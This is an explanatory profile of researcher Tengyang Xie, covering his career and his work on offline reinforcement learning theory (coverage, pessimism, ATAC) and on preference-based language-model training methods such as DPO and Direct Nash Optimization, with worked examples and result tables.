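# Tengyang Xie: from reinforcement learning theory at Illinois to language-model alignment at Wisconsin

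## Posts, collaborators and public statements

Tengyang Xie is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He works on reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with decisions and their consequences, and more recently on using it to train language models from people's preferences. In most of his early work, which is mathematical, he studies how much data a learner needs, and what kind, to find a good way of acting.

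### The basic terms

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner meets a situation, called a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write the quantity to maximise as J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. This is the total reward that π earns on average, where the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. In medicine, the state might be a patient's condition, the action a treatment, the reward some measure of recovery, and the policy a treatment rule. The problem is hard because actions change what comes next. For example, a drug that helps this week may rule out a better option next month.

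Much of Xie's work concerns where the data come from. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines online RL as a setting in which the learner can repeatedly run a policy and observe the result. In offline RL, the learner has only a fixed log of past decisions. A hospital's records, for example, contain the outcomes of the treatments that doctors gave but no direct evidence about the ones they withheld. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would reach. Even with a large log, it is hard to evaluate a policy that often reaches states and actions the log doesn't include.

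Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies these ideas to language models. The model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the response is the action. Nobody can write a formula for a good response, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, and commonly fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well, while keeping it close to the model they started from. In Xie's papers, alignment means making a language model's responses match preferences measured in this way. Debates about AI risk commonly use the word more broadly, often to cover whether a system's aims agree with what people want at all.

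### From Illinois to Wisconsin

Xie earned his doctorate at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The university dates his dissertation to 13 July 2023 and his degree to August 2023. Nan Jiang advised him and chaired his committee, whose other members were David Forsyth, R. Srikant, Emma Brunskill and Xi Chen.

Xie (2023) writes in *Reinforcement learning with offline data* that RL had mastered Go and learned to play the video game StarCraft II, but had done little outside simulation. He attributes this to how RL normally learns, which is by repeatedly running its latest policy, collecting the results and revising the policy. In robotics, autonomous driving or healthcare, each round costs money and may hurt someone. Researchers had long studied off-policy learning, which allows the policy that gathers the data to differ from the one being learned, but Xie writes that most such methods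 struggle when they have only data collected in the past. He aimed to develop "a complete solution for reinforcement learning with offline data".

He divides the work into three parts. Part I covers the foundations of offline RL, including the weakest assumption about the learner's function class (the set of candidate functions from which it picks its estimates) that still permits offline RL, and the basic principle an offline algorithm should follow. Part II presents algorithms that are provably efficient and perform well in practice, including some that combine the strengths of offline RL and imitation learning, in which a learner copies the behaviour in its data. Part III goes beyond fixed data and examines how the ideas and conditions of offline learning relate to those of online learning.

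Xie's papers from these years match the parts closely enough to guess at the chapters. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2021), which he wrote with Jiang alone, fits the question about minimal assumptions; Jiang notes on his homepage that people had believed the result impossible. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Xie, Cheng and colleagues, seems to fit the question of principle, since it gives a way to choose policies using a cautious estimate of their value. Part II probably covers the method in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, which Jiang describes in one line as combining that kind of caution with imitation learning. The remaining chapters probably draw on *Policy Finetuning* (2021), whose subtitle is nearly the heading of Part III, and the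 2022 coverage paper.

After Illinois, Xie became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research, in its New England and New York City labs. He then joined UW–Madison, where *CDIS Welcomes New Faculty Members*, an undated notice from the School of Computer, Data & Information Sciences (CDIS), lists him among the arrivals. He very probably started in autumn 2024, after about a year at Microsoft, since the notice mentions courses "this fall" and includes a statistician, Yuling Yan, who took a doctorate in 2023 and had just finished a one-year fellowship at MIT. The 2025 survey with Jiang gives Xie's title as assistant professor at Wisconsin, as does *Tengyang Xie*, a UW–Madison Data Science Institute directory page that places him in the Department of Computer Sciences.

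On 1 July 2026 the university launched a College of Computing & Artificial Intelligence, its first new standalone college or division since 1983. Schmitt's alumni magazine article, *The UW's AI Moment*, reports that the three units of the old CDIS (computer sciences, statistics and the Information School) form the core of the new college. Xie's department, computer sciences, is therefore now part of the college.

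He also supervises doctoral students there, including Xuanfei Ren, who finished a mathematics degree in China in 2024. *Welcome to Xuanfei Ren's Homepage!* describes Ren's interests in AI agents and RL, which include both theory and experiment.

### Collaborators, and when the Microsoft work began

Nan Jiang, Xie's doctoral adviser, worked with him throughout his early career. Jiang received his doctorate from Michigan in 2017, spent a year as a postdoc at Microsoft Research in New York, and joined Illinois in 2018, where he is now an associate professor. Xie was one of his first two doctoral graduates, both in 2023. Jiang's CV, which runs to about March 2024, lists ten published papers with Xie. The earliest, *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019), is about learners that seldom change their policy. Xie returns to that concern in his dissertation, where he criticizes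 methods that need constant policy switching. *Q⋆ Approximation Schemes for Batch RL* (2020) followed, and from then on most of the joint papers concern fixed data. Their 2025 survey in the journal *Statistical Science* came out after Xie had left both Illinois and Microsoft.

Xie was working with Microsoft researchers at least two years before he joined the company. The June 2021 pessimism paper lists him at Illinois and Ching-An Cheng and Paul Mineiro at Microsoft Research. Cheng and Xie were also equal first contributors to the 2022 actor-critic paper, a runner-up for the outstanding paper award at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A third joint paper, *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, appeared in 2023. The affiliations on these papers do not show whether Xie also interned at Microsoft as a student.

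Xie's tie to Microsoft was closest in June 2022, with *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022). Six of the paper's eight authors were at Microsoft, five in New York and one in New England, the two labs where Xie later held his postdoc. Its subject is fairly distant from the rest of his doctoral work. The learner sees a context x and picks an action a. The environment then produces a hidden reward r of 0 or 1 and a feedback signal y that the learner can see. The learner has to work out from the signals alone which actions earned the reward.

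An earlier version of this problem, set out by Xie and others in 2021, assumed that the feedback depended only on the reward. Xie and colleagues later gave an example where that assumption fails. A person thinks of a number, a machine displays its guess, and a brain scan records the reaction. The scan reflects the digit on the screen as well as the person's judgment of whether it is right. Some assumption is still needed, because the learner would gain no information from feedback that merely repeated the context and the action. Xie and colleagues therefore assumed only that, once the action and the reward are fixed, the feedback does not depend on the context.

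This is enough to build a method. For each action, the learner fits two functions, one that predicts the reward from the context and one that decodes it from the feedback. It adjusts them to agree on contexts and feedback that occurred together and to disagree on shuffled pairs. For a given action, the hidden reward is the only link between context and feedback, so the functions that do this best also separate rewarded cases from unrewarded ones. They don't show which group is which, because swapping 0 and 1 throughout fits the data equally well. To tell the groups apart, the learner needs a baseline policy whose results for each action are already known to be clearly good or clearly bad. For instance, the baseline could give the same answer every time if that answer is known to be usually wrong. The paper proves that the method finds a near-optimal policy under these conditions, and tests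 it on standard classification datasets and on real brain-scan data in a simulated task. RLHF poses a related problem, because it also has to infer the reward from people's reactions.

Dylan Foster was the New England author on that paper. His Microsoft Research profile described him as a principal researcher working at the intersection of machine learning and decision making. It listed a doctorate from Cornell and a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT. He and Xie contributed equally to the October 2022 coverage paper, which they wrote with Jiang, Yu Bai of Salesforce and Sham Kakade of Harvard. *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also has Foster, Jiang and Xie among its authors. Both papers apply tools from offline RL to the online setting, continuing Part III of the dissertation.

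Xie's other regular co-authors appear mainly on the language-model papers. Akshay Krishnamurthy, an RL theorist at Microsoft Research, had published with Jiang in 2017 and hosted one of Jiang's job talks that year, while at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Krishnamurthy and Xie wrote *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), on how a language model can seek out informative responses during preference training, with co-authors including Foster, Microsoft researcher Corby Rosset and MIT learning theorist Alexander Rakhlin. Rosset was first author of *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), on a training method based on comparisons between responses, and Cheng and Xie were among the co-authors. Rakhlin and Xie also worked with Zeyu Jia on *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), which examines whether to reward a model for each step of its reasoning or only for the final result.

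### What Xie has said about his aims

In its welcome notice, UW–Madison CDIS gave Xie's research goal as "to unlock seemingly impossible capabilities through reinforcement learning", and added that he would teach a course in machine learning. A single sentence in a faculty announcement is thin evidence of his thinking, and it does not specify which capabilities he had in mind.

Xie's own writing is more definite and has stayed fairly consistent over time. In his dissertation abstract, he describes bringing the successes of RL from simulation into the real world as a "lofty, long-term objective". Two years later, Jiang and Xie described much the same problem in their survey. They quote a remark by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, that much of the field is about planning from a model of the environment rather than learning. That works for games, where the simulator is exact and a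 bad move does no harm. Jiang and Xie instead use the examples of clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where patients, users and students are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient's psychology or biology, and an algorithm that experiments freely will make its worst decisions early, on real people. Offline RL can instead learn from records that an organisation already keeps routinely.

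The possible harm discussed in the survey is thus harm to people while an algorithm is still learning by trial and error. That is a practical reason for studying fixed data, and it does not imply a position on the risks of advanced AI or on how governments should regulate it. Neither the dissertation abstract nor the university's notice addresses those questions, and Xie's theorems and choice of co-authors are not evidence of his views on them.

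## Theorems on learning from fixed data

Most of Xie's theoretical papers from Illinois concern offline RL, where the first difficulty is evaluating a new policy using data logged by an old one. Jiang and Xie point out that offline RL has no test as simple as the one used in supervised learning. Researchers can test a program trained to recognise cats, for example, by counting its errors on labelled images it hasn't seen.

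### Why reweighting past trajectories fails

An obvious remedy is importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories (complete sequences of states, actions and rewards) that the new policy is more likely to produce than the old one. For each step, the method divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's. It then multiplies the trajectory's total reward by the product of these ratios. The average of these weighted rewards is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value, provided the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take.

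Multiplying the ratios across steps makes the estimate unreliable for long trajectories. If the old policy chose evenly between two actions and the new policy always takes the first, each matching step contributes a factor of 1/0.5 = 2, so a matching trajectory of 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million. A trajectory that contains the other action even once has a weight of zero. Only about one trajectory in a million matches, so a log of 10,000 trajectories has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimate is zero however good the new policy is. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon because the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

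An environment with only one state illustrates the problem with importance sampling. In it, 10,000 trajectories of 20 steps contain about 100,000 uses of the first action, which is ample for estimating its reward. Importance sampling can't exploit this because it treats each sequence of actions as a separate case, even though they all return to the same state.

### Value functions, coverage and completeness

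Methods that do exploit it estimate a value function. Q^π(s,a) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average if it starts in state s with action a and follows π from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q^π(s′,π)],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and Q^π(s′,π) is the average value there of the actions π would take. The right-hand side defines a one-step update, written T^π, which turns any guess f into a new guess T^πf. The true value function is the only one that the update leaves unchanged.

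With value functions, the data need only cover individual states and actions. Jiang and Xie measure this by C_π, the largest value of d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a), where d^π is the share of (discounted) time that π spends on a state and action, and d^D is their share of the data. In the one-state example, the new policy always takes an action that makes up half the data, so C_π is 2 rather than a million. For n recorded steps and a finite set F of candidate value functions, the error in estimating the policy's value is then at most of the order of

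(V_max/(1−γ)) √(C_π log(|F|/δ)/n),

where V_max is the largest possible total reward and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

This bound also requires an assumption about F. The natural one is realizability, which means that F contains the true value function. The corresponding assumption is usually enough in supervised learning, but not in RL. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter class that contains the true function. The method repeatedly fits a function to the one-step update of its last estimate, and that update may lie outside F.

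Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring T^πf to be in F for every f in F. The assumption is awkward because adding a candidate g to F means that T^πg must be in F too. Enlarging the class can therefore worsen the violation of completeness, whereas in supervised learning it never moves the best candidate further from the truth.

Choosing the candidate with the smallest squared Bellman error on the data is unreliable, because the Bellman equation concerns an average over next states and each record shows only one. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to two states that a candidate values at 0 and 1. Ignoring rewards and discounting, the correct value for the action is 0.5, yet every record shows a squared error of 0.25. This noise is smaller for candidates that assign similar values to the possible next states, so the comparison is biased towards them. Under completeness, F contains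 the best predictor of each update, so the learner can estimate the noise and subtract it.

### Learning with realizability alone

In 2019 Jinglin Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability and well-spread data are not enough to learn the best policy's value function, Q*, from a reasonable amount of data. Xie and Jiang proved in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020; ICML 2021) that realizability is enough if the data satisfy a stronger condition.

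Their method, Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT), builds on the observation that learning is stable when the candidates are piecewise constant, meaning that they divide the states and actions into groups and assign one value to each group. Most useful classes don't have this structure. Grouping states and actions only where every candidate is constant would produce far too many groups, so BVFT compares two candidates at a time. It rounds their values to a grid and groups the states and actions on which both rounded functions are constant. The number of groups depends on the fineness of the grid, not on the number of states. BVFT then measures how much each candidate changes under a one-step update fitted to those groups. If Q* is one of the two, it barely changes, while a bad candidate changes noticeably. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may be meaningless, but this does no harm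 because every wrong candidate is also compared with Q*. BVFT picks the candidate whose largest change across all its comparisons is smallest.

The guarantee requires data in proportion to C²/(ε⁴(1−γ)⁸), where ε is the permitted loss, so halving the loss takes sixteen times as much data. The method also has to compare every pair of candidates, which is infeasible for a large class. Xie and Jiang suggest using it instead to choose among a handful of value functions that other algorithms have already trained.

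BVFT's guarantee requires a strict condition on the data. In the log, every action must have a reasonable probability in every state, and the ratio P(s′|s,a)/μ(s′) must stay below a constant C_S for every state s, action a and next state s′, where μ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data. (The C in the guarantee is C_S multiplied by a similar constant for actions.) This restricts the environment as well as the log. If each action in a given state always leads to the same next state, P is 1 for that next state, so each such state must make up at least 1/C_S of the data, and there can be at most C_S of them. Xie and Jiang needed this condition because errors in BVFT spread through the artificial environment that the grouping creates, and a policy's behaviour in the real environment is a poor guide to the artificial one. They also constructed a simple case in which BVFT fails under the more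 common condition of all-policy coverage, which bounds C_π for every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022), by Zhan and colleagues, also describes BVFT's assumption as stronger than all-policy coverage.

According to the abstract, BVFT "breaks the hardness conjecture", with the stronger data requirement given in brackets. That qualification matters because the conjecture concerned the usual condition, and Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021) proved it correct in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In 2020, Xie, Philip Amortila and Jiang had already shown that no finite amount of data is enough under a still weaker condition, which requires only that the data reveal differences between candidates.

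### Pessimism

All-policy coverage is a strong requirement. If two actions lead to different states at every step, so that the possible histories form a tree, there are about a million paths after 20 steps, and no log can cover them all well. Pessimism achieves the more realistic aim of doing as well as any policy that the log does cover.

In a simple example, option A was tried 1,000 times and earned an average reward of 0.70, while option B was tried 4 times and averaged 0.75. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of the observed mean plus or minus √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)), where n is the number of trials. The margin is 0.043 for A and 0.679 for B.

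| Option | Trials | Mean | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 1 (capped) |

A learner that compares the averages picks B. If the rewards are all 0 or 1, B succeeded three times out of four, and an option with a true success rate of 0.5 would do at least that well 31% of the time. A pessimistic learner compares the lower bounds and picks A.

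If both intervals contain the true means, the option this rule chooses is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as any rival's lower bound. The learner therefore loses, relative to a rival, at most the gap between that rival's true mean and its lower bound. That loss is at most 0.09 relative to A but could be 0.93 relative to B, so the rule offers almost no protection against missing a good but poorly tested option.

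With many steps, it is harder to find the lower bound. The error bound above contains C_π, which depends on where π would go, and the learner doesn't know that. An earlier approach subtracts a penalty at each poorly tested state and action. In the pessimism paper of 2021, Xie and colleagues argue that such penalties can make the learner too cautious, and that they need stronger assumptions than completeness. Their alternative, Bellman-consistent pessimism, applies caution only once, to the value of the whole policy at the starting state s₀:

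1. For a policy π, compute each candidate's Bellman error on the data, with the estimated noise subtracted.
2. Keep every candidate whose error is below a threshold ε. These are the value functions consistent with the data. The threshold shrinks roughly as 1/n, and is just large enough that the true Q^π very probably survives.
3. Find the lowest value that any surviving candidate gives to π at s₀. Since Q^π is among the survivors, π is worth at least this much.
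4. Repeat for every policy, and choose the one with the highest such lower bound.

In symbols, the chosen policy maximises over π the minimum of f(s₀,π) over the surviving f. The guarantee follows as it did with A and B. For any policy π that the data cover, the chosen policy's value falls short of J(π) by at most the order of (V_max/(1−γ)) √(C log(|F||Π|/δ)/n), plus a term for any failure of realizability or completeness. Π is the set of policies considered, and C measures how much larger the candidates' Bellman errors can be on the states and actions π visits than on the data. C never exceeds the density ratio C_π and can be much smaller, because states and actions may differ in ways that don't affect any candidate's Bellman error.

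If the log doesn't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds against the best policy it does cover. If a single policy in Π produced the log, that policy is always covered, with C = 1, so the learner does at worst slightly less well than the people or system whose records it used. This may be the most useful part of the theorem for a hospital, though it holds only with high probability and under the assumptions about F.

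Searching every policy is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also give a version that improves one policy step by step, Pessimistic Soft Policy Iteration (PSPI). It begins with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round it finds a low-valued function f_t that fits the data for the current policy π_t, by minimising f(s₀,π_t) plus a penalty for Bellman error. It then updates the policy by

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) exp(η f_t(s,a)),

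where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1 and two equally likely actions valued at 0.7 and 0.3, the first action's probability rises to about 60%. The final policy picks one of the rounds at random at the start of each trajectory and follows that round's policy throughout. The change has a statistical cost, since the proven error falls only as n^(−1/5), compared with n^(−1/2) for the exhaustive search. Halving the error would take 32 times as much data instead of four.

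For linear value functions with d features and few actions, the exhaustive method improves on the best earlier data requirement by a factor of d. Chen pointed out a mistake in the conference version's proof of this result, and the authors fixed it by changing the class of policies. According to the acknowledgements, Xie did part of the work while at Microsoft Research, evidently as a student.

### From coverage to coverability

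In a 2022 paper, Xie and colleagues applied the idea of coverage to online RL, which has no fixed log. They asked what follows if some log could cover all policies well, even though the learner doesn't have it and doesn't know what it would contain. They defined the coverability coefficient, C_cov, as the smallest all-policy coverage coefficient that any data distribution could achieve. It is a property of the environment and the set of policies.

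They prove that C_cov can also be calculated from the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state and action at a given step. These probabilities are added up for each step, and C_cov is the largest total. In the 20-step tree, some policy reaches each of the million or so endpoints with certainty, so C_cov is about a million. In a video game with 50 underlying situations and 4 actions, it is at most 200, however many screen images the game can display. Irrelevant background movement doesn't raise it either, if the player's actions don't affect that movement.

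The main theorem concerns GOLF, an existing optimistic algorithm. Like the 2021 method, GOLF keeps the value functions consistent with the data so far, but it follows the one that predicts the highest reward, observes the result and repeats. Under Bellman completeness, its regret (the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best policy) is at most of order H√(C_cov T log|F|), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per round. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows.

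The proof splits the learner's experience of each state and action into two phases. In the first, its past policies have rarely reached that state and action, and its estimates there may be badly wrong. Coverability limits the total regret from these visits to about 2C_cov for each of the H steps. In the second, the learner's past data cover the state and action well enough that small errors on old data imply small errors on new data.

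The weaker kinds of coverage that make pessimism attractive don't guarantee efficient online learning. The distribution that the best policy produces always covers that policy perfectly, so the existence of such a distribution doesn't indicate how hard the policy is to find. Xie and colleagues also show that coverage of Bellman errors, the flexible measure from the pessimism paper, can be good in environments where any online learner needs exponentially many trajectories. Their counterexample relies on averaging the coverage over steps. They leave open whether good coverage at every step would be enough, and whether the main theorem needs completeness.

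### Where the theory stands

The survey presents these results as tradeoffs between assumptions about data and assumptions about candidates. Zhan and colleagues found another tradeoff. The dataset need only cover the best policy if one set of candidates contains that policy's value function and a second contains its density ratio to the data, but the error shrinks slowly as the dataset grows.

| What the data must cover | What the candidates must satisfy | Extra data to halve the error |
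|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Bellman completeness | 4 times |
| Every policy | Realizability only | No general guarantee possible |
| Every possible next state, in BVFT's strong sense | Realizability only | 16 times |
| The policy to compete with | Completeness, with pessimism | 4 times (exhaustive search) |
| The best policy | Realizability of its value function and density ratio | 64 times |

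*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the question of how much data is necessary as settled for model-based offline RL, in which the learner estimates how the environment responds to actions. Much remains open under general value-function approximation. Jiang and Xie note that PSPI adjusts the action probabilities in each state independently, while a policy from a restricted class, such as a neural network of fixed size, may have to do worse in one state to do better in another. Nobody has an efficient method with comparable guarantees for that case. The log|F| in the bounds is also a crude measure for neural networks, and finer measures from deep learning theory are hard to apply because the targets the learner fits depend on its own earlier estimates from the same data.

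Perhaps the most serious gap for medical uses is hidden information. The theory assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If it doesn't, the learner can treat the entire history as the state, but then the data must cover whole histories, and the exponential weights return. The problem is worse if doctors chose treatments partly on signs they never recorded, because a treatment may then look better than it is if the patients who received it were already likely to do well. Jiang and Xie list this as a problem that needs tools from causal inference.

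Other researchers still build on the 2021 work. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) revisits how to learn the best policy's value function from incomplete data, and *OPRIDE* (2026) uses Bellman-consistent pessimism as a base algorithm for offline learning from preferences.

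## Methods tested by experiment, from control tasks to language models

The pessimism paper of 2021 contained proofs but no experiments. Xie then worked with Ching-An Cheng and others on two methods that they tested, one on simulated robots in 2022 and one on a language model in 2024. Both methods score a policy by comparing it with another policy, and the practical version of each differs from the version in the proofs.

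### Doing at least as well as the data

A pessimistic learner needs a setting for how cautious to be, and a bad setting can remove its protection against untested choices. Suppose doctors have always given drug A, and the learner is so cautious that it ignores the recorded outcomes. Either drug could then be worth anything from 0 to 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so comparing worst cases gives the learner no reason to avoid drug B, which nobody has tried.

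Cheng and colleagues' Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC) instead compares each policy with the one that produced the data. Always giving A scores 0, because the doctors always gave A. Switching to B scores −1 in the worst case, where A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The learner therefore keeps giving A, even when the caution is set far too high.

ATAC is a game between an actor, which is the policy π, and a critic, which is a value function f that makes the actor look as bad as the data allow. If μ is the policy behind the data, the actor's score is

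L(π,f) = E_μ[f(s,π) − f(s,a)].

L(π,f) is the average gap, over the recorded states, between the value of the actor's choice and the value of the recorded action. For a given policy π, the critic picks the f that minimises L(π,f) + βE(π,f), where E is the average squared Bellman error on the data and β sets how closely the critic must fit the data. The actor then looks for the policy with the highest L, given the f that the critic picks for that policy.

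The protection follows in three steps, if the critic's candidates include every policy's true value function and the actor is able to copy μ:

1. When f is the true value function Q^π, L equals (1−γ)(J(π) − J(μ)), which is the actor's real advantage over μ times a constant.
2. Q^π has no Bellman error, so the critic could always pick it without a penalty. Any other f that the critic prefers must make L at least as low. The actor's score therefore never overstates its advantage.
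3. An actor that copies μ scores 0 whatever f is. The best available score is therefore at least 0, and the policy that earns it is worth at least J(μ).

None of these steps depends on β. At β = 0 the rewards have no effect on the critic, and the actor can do no better than imitate the data. With a finite log, the guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as the log grows, provided β grows more slowly than the number of records, N. Matching the best policy that the data cover is harder because it requires a well-chosen β and the proven error bound shrinks only as N^(−1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as much data.

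### Results on simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested a neural-network version on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. A score of 0 is roughly random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The table shows some of their results. The scores for ATAC and ATAC₀, a variant that uses the absolute lower bound from the 2021 paper, are medians over ten runs. The scores for two leading methods of the time, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), come from those methods' own papers.

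| Log | Policy behind the data | ATAC | ATAC₀ | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 48.6 | 94.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 32.6 | 73.9 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 62.4 | 86.7 |
| Half-cheetah, random | −0.1 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 35.4 | – |
| Robot hand with pen, human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 37.5 | 71.5 |

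ATAC did best where the log held many poor attempts and some good ones. The benefit of relative scoring is clearest in the medium-expert row, where ATAC₀ ended well below the policy that produced the data and ATAC ended well above it. ATAC learned little from the random log, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a learning rate too low for that task.

In the last row, no method in the comparison improved on the data, which came from human demonstrations and from policies that imitated them. This is the most worrying result for uses outside simulation, because data such as hospital records also come from people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on more than the current state, in which case the actor could not copy them and the guarantee would not apply.

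They also chose β separately for each log by running the trained policies in the simulator, which a purely offline learner couldn't do. They argue that the guarantee makes such trials safer, because a practitioner can start at β = 0 and raise it until performance drops, without deploying anything much worse than the existing policy. On the hopper, ATAC beat the policy that generated the data at every β they tried except very large ones.

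### Where the practical version leaves the proof

In their survey, Jiang and Xie argue that the theoretical guarantee does not hold for the practical version. The proof requires the critic to solve a minimisation problem exactly, but that problem contains a second optimisation, which estimates the noise in the Bellman error, and nested problems like this are hard to solve with neural networks. Cheng and colleagues instead trained the critic partly towards targets from a delayed copy of itself, a common technique in deep RL. When they used only the delayed targets on one hopper dataset, the error diverged. Training without them was stable but gave poor policies, so they used an even mix of the two.

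Jiang and Xie attribute the weakness to the order of such updates. In a task with a fixed number of steps, the updates settle the values of the last steps first and work backwards. Pessimism about the starting state should be able to lower the values of later steps too, but those values are already fixed by the time the updates reach the starting state. Jiang and Xie describe the program as an implementation of PSPI, the step-by-step algorithm of 2021, so their criticism applies most directly to ATAC₀, whose pessimism acts only at the starting state. ATAC applies pessimism at every recorded state, but its critic uses the same kind of update. The theorem and the benchmark scores therefore support two different algorithms, and good scores are weak evidence that the theorem's guarantee holds for the algorithm that was tested.

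### Direct preference optimization

In D4RL the simulator supplies the true score, whereas RLHF first has to infer a reward r from people's choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, the probability that people prefer response y⁺ to y⁻ is σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), where x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). RLHF then trains the language model on that reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, called the reference model.

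Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), merges the two stages. The derivation in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) starts from the policy that solves the second stage for a given reward:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry model leaves a loss that contains only the language model and its reference:

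−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] ).

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical, so the implied preference is 50%. With β = 0.1, the implied preference reaches 70% when the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have grown about 4,800-fold. For responses of a few hundred words, this takes a shift of only one or two per cent in the probability of each word.

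### Preferences that run in a circle

Both approaches assume that every response has a score and that responses with higher scores tend to win. Suppose that response A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results put A's score about 0.85 above B's and B's the same amount above C's. A should then beat C 84% of the time, but it wins only 30%. The best compromise gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which loses all the information about which response tends to win.

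Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time.

Any single response in the cycle loses to one of the others 70% of the time. A model that gives each response a third of the time does better. Against A, its chance of winning is 50% when it also gives A (a tie), 30% when it gives B and 70% when it gives C, averaging 50%. The same holds against B and C, so no rival can beat the mixture more than half the time. In game theory, this is called a Nash equilibrium. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) made it the goal of training in *Direct Nash Optimization*.

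### Direct Nash Optimization in theory

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) defines the reward of a response as its chance of beating a response from the current model π_t. The ideal update is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(r_t(x,y)/η),

which has the same form as the policy update in PSPI. In the example, a model that gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each assigns rewards of 0.50 to A, 0.36 to B and 0.64 to C. The update shifts it towards C. Once C is common, B earns the most, and after that A. The rounds therefore circle around the equilibrium, and the convergence result, which Rosset and colleagues take from earlier work by Swamy and colleagues, applies to an even mixture of the models from all rounds.

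The new part is carrying out each update by regression. For a pair of responses, the algorithm computes the target σ(r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂)) and adjusts the model until its implied preference, calculated as in DPO but with π_t as the reference, matches the target. Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared distance from the ideal update is at most on the order of C_t log(|Π|/δ)/N, where C_t measures how well the sampled pairs cover the responses that matter. C_t reflects the coverage idea from Xie's offline work, but here the language model can generate new data at will. Their analysis favours drawing the pairs from the current model or one close to it.

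They also prove that each ideal update beats the previous model at least half the time. This doesn't guarantee steady progress, because if the wins form a cycle, a model could beat its predecessor every round and still end up where it began.

### The practical version and its results

Nobody can calculate the exact win rates, so the practical algorithm approximates them. Each round has four steps:

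1. The current model writes five responses to each prompt.
2. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, supplies a sixth response and grades all six side by side on a six-point scale.
3. The algorithm pairs responses graded 5 or 6 with ones at least two points lower, or one point lower if the better response is the student's own. It adds some pairs from earlier rounds, so that the model doesn't relapse into old faults.
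4. The model trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, and the result starts the next round.

Grading the six responses on one scale always puts them in a consistent order, so that round's pairs can't contain a cycle. The DPO loss is also an approximation, because it uses a target of 1 for each pair. In the theory, win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target is at most σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify the approximation by rescaling the reward and keeping only pairs with a wide gap. They also return the single model that does best on validation data instead of the mixture used in the theory.

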